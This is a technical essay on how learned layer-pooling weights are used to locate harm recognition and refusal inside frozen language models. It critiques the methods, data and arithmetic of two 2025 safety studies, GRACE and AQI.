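# Learned layer weights and where safety behaviour sits in a language model

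## Layers, hidden states and three meanings of "where"

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text by passing the text through a stack of processing stages called layers, usually several dozen of them. Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, and researchers want to know which layers that behaviour depends on. The answer would help someone building a monitor for dangerous requests choose a layer to watch, and help someone repairing a model that refuses too little choose a layer to change. One method that needs little compute leaves the model unchanged and learns a small set of weights that blend the vectors from all its layers so that safe and unsafe examples separate. It treats the layers with large weights as the ones that matter. Two 2025 studies, GRACE and AQI, applied this method to safety. How well the weights show where a behaviour happens depends on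 what the vector at each layer contains and on what "where" means.

### One request, layer by layer

Most current chat models are decoder-only transformers, which produce text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time and process each token without drawing on later ones. Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb. Software splits the request into tokens and adds a few template tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The model then looks up a starting vector, h_0, for each token. This vector is a list of numbers, hundreds long in a small model and up to tens of thousands long in a large one.

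Every layer then works on every token in two steps. An attention step brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a second small network, the MLP, transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, so if u_l stands for everything layer l adds (the layer update), then

h_l = h_(l-1) + u_l

and, unrolled back to the start,

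h_l = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_l.

The vector h_l is the token's hidden state after layer l, and the running sum is called the residual stream. The formula leaves out some rescaling between layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. Layers read from it and write to it, but the stream itself computes nothing. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it. They saw hints that some components delete information by reading it and writing its negative.

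After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. By then, that hidden state can hold information from the whole prompt. The software converts the scores to probabilities and picks a token, perhaps "Sorry". The model then runs again with that token appended, so a written refusal takes many passes.

Because the hidden state is a running sum, it can be hard to tell which layer added a piece of information. The hidden state after layer 20 is the hidden state after layer 19 plus one update, so the two are usually similar. If a sign of danger appears in the hidden state after layer 20, either layer 20 or an earlier layer, such as layer 6, may have added it.

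### Recognising harm and refusing

Refusal is the behaviour of declining a request. Harm recognition is the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests, whether or not it then refuses. The two usually occur together, so it is easy to measure one and report it as the other.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, used a model's mistakes to distinguish the two properties. They collected harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, and checked whether the hidden states for these requests were closer to those for refused harmful requests or answered harmless ones. At the last token of the user's instruction, the hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful, but at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens, they grouped by whether the model refused. The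 researchers also computed a direction for each property by taking the difference between the average hidden states of two groups. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity of the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

Adding either direction to the hidden states of a harmless request can make a model refuse it, so refusal alone does not distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction flipped answers about harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". A commenter on the researchers' online summary objected that answering "No" is not refusing. The researchers agreed that their refusal direction may have a shallow effect, making models produce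 words they use when they refuse, and left open whether models also represent the idea of declining to answer.

Later work supports the separation but also complicates it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) gives a cosine of 0.16 for GPT-OSS, a newer reasoning model. But only two of the four models it compared seemed to base refusal on harm in particular, and for one of these, GPT-OSS, the evidence was correlational. In another, refusal followed moral content more broadly, and the last was unclear. In *HARC* (2026), the similarity of the two directions varies from layer to layer, and in Llama-3.1-8B they diverge most in the late layers. A model can also fail to produce harmful text without refusing. The experiments in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) impaired a model's ability to produce harmful answers while leaving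 refusal intact, and also did the reverse.

Layer weights trained to separate harmful from harmless prompts are used to locate harm recognition, and weights trained to separate refused from answered prompts are used to locate refusal. If the model refuses every harmful prompt in the training set and answers all the others, the two sets of labels are identical, and the weights can't be used to distinguish harm recognition from refusal.

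### Blending the layers

The basic tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from hidden states. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden-state vector by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. The model is frozen, meaning its parameters stay fixed while the probe is trained. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) points out that otherwise the model could rearrange its internal representations to suit the probe, and the probe would then measure the effects of its own training.

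An ordinary probe looks at one layer. Layer pooling gives it all of them at once, as a weighted sum:

p = α_1 h_1 + α_2 h_2 + … + α_L h_L,

where L is the number of layers, no weight α_l is negative, and the weights sum to one. (Some versions include h_0.) The set of weights is the layer-weight profile. In static pooling one profile serves every prompt; in prompt-dependent pooling a small trained function computes a new profile for each.

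Training usually adjusts one unrestricted score per layer, and a fixed function turns the scores into weights. Suppose a three-layer model has scores of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.2. The usual function, softmax, raises the constant e to the power of each score, giving 2.72, 1.82 and 0.82, then divides these by their total, 5.36, to get weights of about 0.51, 0.34 and 0.15. Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo (2016) introduced in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, subtracts a single threshold from all the scores and sets anything negative to zero. The threshold is the value that makes the results sum to one. Here it is (1.0 + 0.6 − 1) / 2 = 0.3, so the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

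| Layer | Score | Softmax weight | Sparsemax weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.15 | 0 |

Sparsemax often gives a layer a weight of exactly zero, which softmax never does, so the same scores can make layer 3 look like a minor contributor under softmax and a non-contributor under sparsemax. A sparsemax zero means only that the layer's score fell below a threshold set by the other layers' scores. According to Martins and Astudillo's derivatives, a small change to a zero-weight layer's score changes none of the weights, so that score gets no gradient during training and the layer can stay at zero.

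Learned layer weights come from ELMo, a system for representing words in context. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) let each task learn its own softmax weights over the layers of a frozen language model. They did this to improve performance, but the gain over a plain average of the layers was small (85.2 against 85.0 on a question-answering test). They plotted the weights only briefly, but a year later Tenney and colleagues used such weights as a main tool for locating grammar and meaning in the layers of another model, BERT.

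### Readable, written, used

"Where does refusal live?" can mean three things. It can mean after which layers a probe can recover the property from the hidden state (reading), which layer computes the property and adds it to the residual stream (writing), or at which depth later layers use the property to produce the behaviour, so that changing it there would change what the model does (use).

An invented model with four layers shows how far apart the answers can lie. It follows a pattern that *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes for transformers built by hand, in which each layer fills in its own entries of the vector and can see everything that earlier layers filled in. Layer 1 writes the topic, explosives. Layer 2 works from the topic and the wording and writes a judgement of harm. Layer 3 looks at that judgement and writes a decision to refuse, and layer 4 looks at the decision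 and writes a push towards the word "sorry". ("Judgement" and "decision" are labels for numbers in a vector.) For the request to build a bomb, the hidden state of the final token fills up like this:

| After layer | Topic | Harm | Refuse | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A question about the history of explosives has the same topic and stays at 1, 0, 0, 0 all the way up.

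A probe for harm fails after layer 1, where the two requests look the same, and works perfectly after layers 2, 3 and 4. But only layer 2 writes the harm judgement, and only layer 3 uses it. Setting the harm entry to zero between layers 2 and 3 makes the model answer the bomb request. Although the probe works equally well between layers 3 and 4, zeroing the entry there still leaves the model saying "sorry", because layer 4 uses only the decision.

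If we apply layer pooling to the same model, a classifier that only has to tell the two requests apart can do so from layer 2, 3 or 4, and nothing favours layer 2. If training instead rewards distance between the pooled vectors, the best profile puts all its weight on layer 4, even though that layer had no part in recognising the harm. The requests differ in three entries at layer 4, which gives a distance of 1.73, compared with 1 after layer 2.

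Each question needs its own kind of evidence. Probes test where information can be read from the hidden states. A layer-weight profile addresses the same question, because training picks the weights for how well the blended states separate the examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, accepts probes for showing that information is present and for comparing layers, but not as evidence that the model relies on that information. A hidden state can carry leftovers from earlier processing that nothing later in the model uses. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form too complicated for the probe.

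Finding where a property is written means examining each layer's update. The first layer at which a probe detects the property is a clue, but an earlier layer may have written it in a form the probe misses. Attribution methods start from the output and split the final score of a word such as "sorry" into each layer's contribution.

Testing whether a model uses the information in a layer requires intervention, which means changing the layer's activations or parameters and observing what happens to behaviour. For example, researchers can erase the direction a probe has found, or copy part of a hidden state from one prompt into another. This evidence is also incomplete. Barez and colleagues warn that if behaviour survives an erasure, the model may hold a second copy of the information or have another route to the same output, and that a component with a strong effect may still be only a small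 part of the mechanism.

The three meanings of "where" can point to different layers in real models too. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) traced refusal through Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and Indian languages. Harm becomes readable in the middle of the network, where its direction is nearly the same in every language tested. To test where the model uses this information, they took harmful prompts that it had answered and added the harm direction at one layer while it generated a new reply. This turned 93% of the answers into refusals at layer 8, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. The refusal itself is written later. The difference between the hidden states of refused and answered prompts keeps growing up to the last layer, in a direction almost perpendicular to the harm direction, and attribution shows that the last layer contributes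 most to producing refusal words.

The experiment used one model, and an AI judge scored the refusals. The result also depended on more than depth. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 during a single pass, refusal words became more likely at that layer, but the effect had vanished by the output. Adding the direction produced refusals only when they repeated it for every token the model generated.

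## Two studies that learned layer weights for safety

*AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment* (Khanna, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduces GRACE, a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. *Beyond Refusals* (Borah, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) introduces AQI, a score for how well a model's internal vectors separate safe from unsafe text. Both methods keep a chat model frozen and train one weight per layer to push safe and unsafe examples apart, and both papers report that the middle layers matter most. Five people worked on both studies, so this agreement is not independent confirmation.

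### How GRACE trains its weights

Khanna and colleagues start from a weakness in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common training method that makes a preferred answer more probable than a rejected one. When they used DPO to train Llama-3 8B to prefer safe answers, the share of attacks that succeeded fell only from 67.4% to 63.8%. They argue that this is because DPO works on the model's output and leaves the hidden states of harmful answers close to those of safe ones. They call this closeness latent camouflage and designed GRACE to remove it.

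Each training example is a prompt together with an answer, and the examples come in sets of three:

- a safe example from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions
- an unsafe example from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts that tend to draw toxic text from models
- a jailbreak from ALKALI, a benchmark of 9,000 attack prompts that Khanna and colleagues compiled from earlier work.

In their sample set, the safe answer names Budapest as the capital of Hungary, the unsafe answer is a recipe for explosives, and the jailbreak answer explains how to get around a school firewall.

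None of these answers is a refusal, since one answers a harmless question and two comply with harmful requests. Weights trained on such sets could reflect harm recognition, or any of the many other differences between exam questions and attacks, but they can't show where refusal occurs. Khanna and colleagues nevertheless describe the layers with large weights as the ones where refusal and intent emerge.

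The frozen model processes each example and produces a hidden state at every layer, averaged over the tokens. Softmax pooling, with one trainable score per layer, then gives one pooled vector per example. Call these vectors s (safe), u (unsafe) and j (jailbreak), and write ‖s − u‖ for the straight-line distance between two of them. The loss has a separation part and a merging part:

separation = max(0, M − ‖s − u‖) + max(0, M − ‖s − j‖)

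merging = max(0, ‖u − j‖ − δ)

With M = 2.0, the separation part penalises a safe vector only when it lies less than 2.0 from a harmful one. With δ = 1.0, the merging part penalises unsafe and jailbreak vectors that lie more than 1.0 apart.

In a DPO-trained model from the study, the average safe vector was 5.16 from the average unsafe vector and 0.57 from the average jailbreak vector. If a single set of three had those distances, the safe–unsafe penalty would be zero and the safe–jailbreak penalty 1.43. The unsafe and jailbreak vectors would be at least 5.16 − 0.57 = 4.59 apart, so the merging penalty would be at least 3.59. Most of the loss would come from the distance between the two kinds of harmful text, and training would favour layers where their vectors are close together.

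Since the hidden states are fixed, training can lower these penalties only by changing the layer weights. Distances are in absolute units, so a layer's weight can depend on the size of its hidden states as well as on how cleanly it separates the examples.

The full GRACE method adds a preference loss, similar to DPO's but computed from the pooled vectors, and gives the three losses equal weight. With it, average attack success on the chat model Vicuna-1.5 fell from 64.8% to 38.7%. That is a drop of 26 percentage points, or 40% of the original rate. (In one passage, Khanna and colleagues call their headline reduction of 35–39% absolute, but the Vicuna result is that large only in relative terms.)

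The cause of this drop is unclear. A weighted sum of hidden states can't change what a frozen model writes unless something uses the sum to produce text. Khanna and colleagues write in one place that a trained "alignment head" replaces or supplements the model's output layer, and in another that GRACE needs no extra decoder or classifier and adds only the layer weights. If the head caused the drop, the lower attack rate is evidence about the whole system, but it is little evidence about whether the weights found the right layers.

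### The GRACE profile and its ablation

Khanna and colleagues show the learned weights for only one model, which has 30 layers and which they do not name. The weights peak at layers 12–20, are very low in the early layers, and are low and erratic in the last few. They say most models concentrate weight in middle layers such as 12–20. But they also tested Llama models with 70 billion parameters, which have 80 layers, so layers 12–20 would fall in the first quarter of those models, not the middle.

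An ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method, compares three ways of making the pooled vector. It uses the study's own score, AVQI, which measures how much the safe, unsafe and jailbreak clusters overlap. AVQI combines two older ideas from cluster analysis. The first, which the study calls DBS, divides the distance between two cluster centres by the sum of the clusters' average spreads. The second, the Dunn index (DI), divides the smallest distance between any two centres by the diameter of the widest cluster. Then

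AVQI = ½ × [1/DBS(safe, unsafe) + 1/DBS(safe, jailbreak)] + 1/DI.

A rescaling across 21 models sets the best to 0 and the worst to 100.

| Pooled vector | AVQI (lower is better) | Safe–jailbreak DBS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 58.1 | 1.12 |
| Plain average of layers 12–20 | 34.6 | 2.71 |
| Learned weights | 24.3 | 3.81 |

Learned weights do best here, but a plain average of nine middle layers achieves about 70% of their improvement over the final layer. This is decent evidence that the final layer separates these examples badly. It is weaker evidence for the exact shape of the profile, because the learned weights had the advantage of being trained to move these clusters apart, while the other two rows use no learned weights. The ablation's description mentions no held-out examples.

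Both studies omit several useful comparisons from their accounts of pooling. A uniform average of all the layers would show whether learning the weights adds anything to simply using more layers. Testing each layer alone would show whether layers 12–20 are the best ones, and repeated runs from different random seeds would show whether the peak is stable. If weights trained on an untuned base model, which has had no safety training, showed the same peak, safety training could not be its cause.

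The score also has problems. The Dunn index uses the smallest distance between any two of the three centres, including the unsafe–jailbreak distance, which the merging loss is meant to shrink. If that distance is the smallest and it halves while the clusters keep their width, 1/DI doubles and AVQI gets worse. Yet Khanna and colleagues report that adding the merging loss improved AVQI from 48.2 to 24.3, which is possible only if the clusters tightened or the safe cluster moved away by enough to outweigh the effect. They also use DBS inconsistently. In the ablation, a high value is good, but in their before-and-after picture of the clusters, the safe–jailbreak value falls from 2.51 to 0.27 while the distance between centres grows from 0.57 to 5.31.

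Khanna and colleagues also do not explain how they obtained AVQI scores for the closed models in their ranking of 21, which include GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 and Claude. Computing AVQI requires hidden states from every layer, but they ran closed models through the companies' official interfaces, which return text but not hidden states. Any errors in these scores could also affect the open models' scores, because the best and worst raw scores set the scale for every model, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are near opposite ends of the ranking.

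### How far could training have moved the weights?

Khanna and colleagues report enough settings for a rough check on the peak. All layers start with equal weight, which in a 30-layer model is 1/30, or about 0.033. They train with AdamW, a standard optimizer, using a learning rate of 0.00003, batches of 32 examples and three passes through the data.

They do not state the size of the training set. If it has about 9,000 examples, as ALKALI does, one pass takes about 281 steps and three take about 844.

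AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. As a result, one step moves a score by roughly the learning rate at most, however steep the loss is. A score that moved in the same direction at every step would travel about

844 × 0.00003 ≈ 0.025.

If one layer's score rises by 0.025 and another's falls by 0.025, the scores end up 0.05 apart. Softmax turns that gap into a ratio of e^0.05, or about 1.05, so the largest weight is about 5% larger than the smallest. In the 30-layer model, the weights would run from about 0.0325 to 0.0342, and a chart of them would look flat.

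A clear peak in the layer weights takes much more training. For the heaviest layer to have ten times the weight of the lightest, their scores must differ by about 2.3. At the stated learning rate, that takes about 38,000 steps, equivalent to about 136 passes through 9,000 examples or three passes through about 410,000. A learning rate about 45 times higher would also be enough, without the extra training.

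Khanna and colleagues may well have used other settings for the profile. They say they trained the pooling weights with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, and give no learning rate there, so that training could have been a separate run. But the settings they list can't produce the peak they show unless the training set was far larger than assumed.

The calculation also affects what the ablation shows. If the weights stayed within 5% of each other, the "learned weights" in the bottom row gave nearly a uniform average of all layers. The row would then show that averaging every layer beats averaging layers 12–20, which is close to the opposite of the study's interpretation. A comparison with a uniform average would have settled this, but the study didn't include one.

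### How AQI trains its weights and computes its score

AQI also pools the layers of a frozen model, but its training uses only two classes. The data come from LITMUS, a benchmark that Borah and colleagues built for the study. The main text describes LITMUS as 10,000 one-line prompts. Half are safe prompts credited to MMLU, and half are unsafe prompts from HH-RLHF (a collection of conversations from Anthropic), OpenAI's moderation prompts and HateCheck (a test set for hate-speech detectors). An appendix instead describes 500 safe, 500 unsafe and 500 jailbreak examples, each a prompt with an answer, and lists partly different sources.

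The training examples are hard to identify for other reasons. The safe ones come from LITMUS and the unsafe ones from a "consolidated adversarial dataset", but it is unclear how that dataset relates to the unsafe half of LITMUS. Some of the safe prompts can't have come from MMLU in the form shown. One asks for a short poem about perseverance, whereas MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions.

For every pair of a safe vector s and an unsafe vector u, the loss adds

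max(0, M − ‖s − u‖).

This is GRACE's separation term without the merging term. Borah and colleagues do not give a value for M in their description of the loss. They turn scores into weights with sparsemax or a related function, entmax, because they want a profile that picks out a few layers.

Once training has fixed the weights, AQI measures how well the pooled vectors cluster. It uses two indices. Let D be the distance between the safe and unsafe centres, n the total number of examples, and W the sum of every example's squared distance from its own centre. The Xie-Beni index (XBI) is

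XBI = W / (n × D²),

so a low value means tight clusters that lie far apart. The Calinski-Harabasz index (CHI) compares the scatter between clusters, B, with the scatter inside them. For two clusters it is

CHI = (B / W) × (n − 2),

where B adds up each centre's squared distance from the overall centre, multiplied by the number of examples in that cluster. A high value is good. The final score is

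AQI = λ × (1/XBI) + (1 − λ) × CHI,

with λ = 0.5 by default.

Suppose there are 500 safe and 500 unsafe examples, the centres are 2 apart, and the average squared distance from an example to its own centre is 1. Then XBI is 1/4, so 1/XBI is 4. B and W are both 1,000, so CHI is 998. AQI is therefore 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 998 = 501.

Borah and colleagues combine the indices because they regard XBI as a measure of local compactness and CHI as a measure of global separation. With two clusters of fixed size, however, the two indices carry the same information. For equal clusters, B is n × D² / 4, and substituting this into the formulas gives

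CHI = (n − 2)/4 × (1/XBI).

In the example, CHI always equals 249.5 times 1/XBI, so changing λ multiplies every score by the same constant and can't change their ranking.

In an appendix, Borah and colleagues give a second formula, which divides CHI by a reference maximum, raises the result to the power λ, and multiplies that by e^(−XBI) raised to the power 1 − λ. The scores in their batch-size test fit this formula, with a reference maximum of about 39. They run from 0.65 to 0.76, whereas the first formula would put them between 14 and 18. However, the values reported for the two indices in that test don't fit the indices' definitions. For a batch of 128, CHI should be at least 31 times 1/XBI, but the reported CHI is less than twice 1/XBI.

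The main results concern the AQI score more than the layers. Across four versions of Llama-2-Chat 7B, AQI ranged from 0.85 to 0.40 and ranked the versions in the same order as G-Eval, in which GPT-4 grades the model's answers. After further training on ordinary chat data, AQI fell from 0.85 to 0.68, while G-Eval hardly changed (0.83 to 0.82). Borah and colleagues interpret the fall in AQI as an early warning of lost safety. These tests didn't compare the learned weights with a single layer or a uniform average, so they can't show that the learned weights were needed.

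### The weights in AQI's profile

Borah and colleagues describe layers 11–24 of a 30-layer model as dominant, the first five as nearly empty and the last six as highly variable. Their chart prints all 30 weights. If the labels run in layer order, as the steady rise at the start suggests, the totals are these:

| Layers | Total weight | Average per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.115 | 0.012 |
| 11–24 | 0.595 | 0.043 |
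| 25–30 | 0.297 | 0.050 |

Layers 11 to 24 hold the most total weight because there are 14 of them. The last six layers have a slightly higher average weight, and the two highest weights are at layers 30 (0.060) and 29 (0.058). The weights seem to rise and then level off rather than peak in the middle.

The weighting isn't sparse either. Sparsemax was supposed to concentrate the weight on a few layers, but no layer has a weight of zero, possibly because training stopped early. Under sparsemax, while all the weights are above zero, a change in the gap between two scores changes the gap between their weights by the same amount. Under softmax with 30 nearly equal layers, the gap between the weights changes by only about a thirtieth as much.

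Borah and colleagues give no learning rate for the weights. If they used GRACE's settings on 10,000 examples, each score could move by about 0.028 in 938 steps. Starting from 0.033, the weights could then range from about 0.005 to 0.061, close to the reported range of 0.005 to 0.060. The match may be a coincidence, but the spread of the weights may also reflect when training ended.

### Softmax against sparsemax

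The same appendix material also compares softmax with sparsemax, but there Borah and colleagues compute the weights without training. They take a reference vector r, for instance the average over answers known to be safe, and use the cosine similarity between r and the hidden state at each layer as that layer's score. Each example therefore gets its own set of layer weights. A layer scores highly if its hidden state points in nearly the same direction as r, whether or not safe and unsafe examples differ at that layer.

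They applied this to 5,000 answers from Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers. With softmax, layer 31 had an average weight of 0.52 and layer 32 had 0.35. With sparsemax, only one to three layers per example had nonzero weight, often between layers 16 and 25. Borah and colleagues prefer sparsemax because it singles out a few layers, and because AQI varied less between runs when attackers had reworded the prompts, with a standard deviation about 18% higher under softmax.

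These results can't all come from the formulas given. Borah and colleagues describe one jailbreak prompt for which softmax put about 90% of the weight on the top layers and sparsemax picked a middle layer. But softmax and sparsemax both preserve the order of the scores, so if layer 31 has the highest softmax weight for an example, it also has the highest sparsemax weight. Sparsemax can give lower-scoring layers zero weight, but it can't move the weight from layers 31 and 32 to layer 20.

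The softmax weights are also too large to come from cosine similarities alone, which lie between −1 and 1. Even if one layer scored 1 and the other 31 scored −1, softmax would give the top layer only about 0.19. An average of 0.52 is impossible unless the scores are scaled up before the softmax, and the appendix includes no such step.

Sparsemax would also have trouble producing such short lists. It keeps exactly two layers only if their average similarity to r exceeds that of every other layer by at least 0.5. Neighbouring hidden states are usually similar, so gaps that large would be surprising. Sparsemax may still be the better choice for a readable profile, but this experiment is poor evidence that it finds different or better layers.

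### What the weights apply to

AQI's description switches between hidden states and MLP activations, and a profile of one would mean something different from a profile of the other. Borah and colleagues first define the pooled quantity as a layer's "post-GELU MLP activation", the vector inside the MLP after the GELU activation function is applied. A page later, when they introduce the learned weights, they describe it as the hidden state. In the appendix on LITMUS, they return to MLP activations, taken at the final token.

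An MLP activation is computed within one layer, so a large weight on layer 20 would indicate that layer 20 produces the useful information. If the weights apply to hidden states instead, that information could have come from any earlier layer. The Llama models in the experiments don't use GELU in their MLPs, so the first definition can't apply to them as written.

Borah and colleagues also normalise activations layer by layer before they compute AQI, but they do not make clear whether they do this before or after the weighted sum. Normalising first would remove the advantage of layers with large vectors.

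The study also charts how training changes the model's parameters, and this chart seems to conflict with GRACE's learned layer weights. It places "alignment-critical" changes at layers 25–30 and changes specific to ordinary tasks at layers 12–20. According to Borah and colleagues, the learned weights show alignment-critical abstraction at layers 11–24, a range that includes all the layers the chart assigns to ordinary tasks.

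The two maps could both be right. Changing parameters in late layers may affect how the model writes a refusal, while a probe can already detect the harm from hidden states in the middle layers. Kompella and Mahajan found roughly that pattern in Sarvam-30B. But Borah and colleagues do not draw this distinction, and they present the chart with citations to earlier work without saying which model they measured or how.

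Khanna and colleagues interpret the middle layers using citations that give uneven support. They cite *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts* for the claim that transformers go through distinct phases from layer to layer, but the title refers to the middle of a long input. They support a similar claim with *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, but grokking is a change that happens over the course of training rather than across layers. Other titles on their list do concern layers or depth.

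Some of the references are doubtful. Both studies cite a "Belrose et al., 2023" for where safety information sits, but its title is *Language Models Represent Space and Time* in GRACE's reference list and *Where in the Model Is Safety?*, with different co-authors, in AQI's. GRACE's list also has an entry by "John Doe and Jane Smith". The experiments are therefore the only evidence to rely on for the peak at layers 12–20.

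One experiment in AQI's appendices intervenes on the model as well as measuring separation. Borah and colleagues found the layer where safe and unsafe examples differed most by AQI, then copied the hidden state there from an unsafe example into the processing of a safe one. Of the outputs that had been safe, 40.6% became unsafe in TinyLlama and 4.9% in LLaMA 65B. This shows that the copied hidden state can affect behaviour. But a whole hidden state carries the unsafe example's topic and wording along with any sign of harm, so copying it at many other layers might have the same effect. Borah and colleagues don't report which layers they chose or any results from copying at other layers.

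## What the mathematics lets a layer weight mean

Better data and longer training would fix many of the faults in GRACE and AQI. Other limits come from the arithmetic of pooling and would apply even to a flawless study. The most basic one arises because a hidden state is a running sum.

### How much each layer's update counts

In a model with three layers, the pooled vector is

p = α_1 h_1 + α_2 h_2 + α_3 h_3.

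Writing out the running sums replaces h_1 with h_0 + u_1, h_2 with h_0 + u_1 + u_2, and h_3 with h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + u_3. Layer 1's update then appears in all three terms, layer 2's in two and layer 3's in one. Collecting them gives

p = h_0 + (α_1 + α_2 + α_3) u_1 + (α_2 + α_3) u_2 + α_3 u_3.

The starting vector h_0 has a coefficient of 1 because the weights sum to one. In a model with L layers, the update of layer k enters the pooled vector with the cumulative weight

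A_k = α_k + α_(k+1) + … + α_L.

A_1 is always 1. Moving up one layer drops one term from the sum, and no term is negative, so the cumulative weight never rises.

Suppose a profile puts equal weight on layers 12 to 20 and none anywhere else:

| Layer | Layer weight (α) | Weight of the layer's own update (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 1/9 | 1 |
| 16 | 1/9 | 5/9 |
| 20 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 |

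The pooled vector contains everything layer 5 wrote but nothing from layer 25, even though both layers have a weight of zero.

Suppose that layer 6 writes a signal of harm and no later layer changes it. Any profile with all its weight on layer 6 or later passes that signal on at full strength, whether the peak is at layer 7 or layer 20. The peak therefore doesn't show which layer wrote the signal. It marks where the profile stops including updates, and its position depends on whether the later updates enlarge, blur or partly cancel the difference between safe and unsafe examples.

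If the weights that Borah and colleagues printed for AQI apply to hidden states, the update from each of the first ten layers counts for at least 0.89, layer 25's for about 0.30, and layer 30's for 0.06. The first five layers, which they call nearly empty, would then contribute their updates almost in full.

If the late layers in a profile have weights close to zero and the loss is low, the examples can be told apart without anything those layers added.

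The derivation requires hidden states that are running sums. Averaging over tokens, as GRACE does, keeps them running sums, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. AQI describes its method in two ways, and the result doesn't hold for the one that pools MLP activations, because those activations don't accumulate from layer to layer.

Pooling activations from inside the MLPs of different layers is also hard to justify. Stafylakis, Mošner and colleagues (2022), in *Extracting Speaker and Emotion Information from Self-Supervised Speech Models via Channel-Wise Correlations*, explain that a weighted average of layers makes sense because skip connections, the additions that form the residual stream, keep the coordinates aligned, so the 500th number captures something similar at every layer. No skip connection links the inside of one MLP to the inside of the next.

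Normalising each layer before pooling changes the cumulative weights too. If n_l is the length of h_l and every state is divided by its length, the update of layer k counts for

α_k/n_k + α_(k+1)/n_(k+1) + … + α_L/n_L.

After normalisation, the weight on each layer's update still never rises with depth, but it no longer starts at 1. With three equally weighted layers whose states have lengths 1, 2 and 10, the updates count for 0.53, 0.20 and 0.03, compared with 1, 0.67 and 0.33 before normalisation. Since lengths differ between prompts, the same layer weights also make a given layer's update count for different amounts on different prompts.

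Some recent models do not use a plain running sum. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes Attention Residuals, a design by the Kimi Team in which each layer's input is a softmax-weighted blend of earlier layers' outputs. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that the model can learn which earlier outputs to read instead of always summing them equally. If someone pooled these inputs, a later layer's update could count for more than an earlier one's, so the cumulative-weight result would no longer hold.

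### Large vectors attract weight

Let d_l be the difference between the average safe and the average unsafe hidden state after layer l. The difference between the pooled averages is

d = α_1 d_1 + α_2 d_2 + … + α_L d_L.

By the triangle inequality, a sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together, so

‖d‖ ≤ α_1 ‖d_1‖ + α_2 ‖d_2‖ + … + α_L ‖d_L‖.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the layers' own distances, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Putting all the weight on the layer with the largest distance reaches that maximum. Equivalently, the pooled distance is a convex function of the weights, so it has its maximum at a corner of the set of allowed weights, where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

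The same argument covers the average distance over pairs of examples, which is closer to what AQI and GRACE use. Their losses stop falling once a pair is a margin M apart, so the result applies to AQI's loss only while pairs are closer than M. If no single layer separates any pair by M, no blend can either, and the loss is lowest with all the weight on the layer where pairs are farthest apart on average. Borah and colleagues got a profile spread over 30 layers, so either some pairs had reached the margin or training stopped before the loss reached its minimum.

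The layer with the largest weight is the one where the class averages are farthest apart, which may not be the one that separates the classes best. Suppose the averages are 2 apart at layer 10, where examples typically lie 0.5 from their own class average, and 6 apart at layer 30, where they typically lie 6 from it. The classes barely overlap at layer 10 and overlap heavily at layer 30, but a loss that rewards raw distance gives layer 30 more weight.

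Hidden states tend to grow with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains this with a short argument. If L updates each have length 1 and independent random directions, their sum has an expected squared length of L, so after 36 layers the sum is about six times as long as one update. A new layer must write an update of similar length to the sum to have much influence on it, which adds to the growth.

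The measured growth in the length of the hidden states varies between models. Over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analysed, the length rose by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, observed rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, say the length often grows by several orders of magnitude from the input to the final layers. However, their own measurements in 16 models cover the learned multipliers that each layer applies to its normalised input, not the hidden states.

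The growth has little direct effect on the model's own computation. In the common pre-norm design, each layer normalises the hidden state before using it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that the layer's computation therefore depends far more on the state's direction than on its scale. A distance loss does depend on scale, so it can favour a layer for a property that hardly matters to the next layer.

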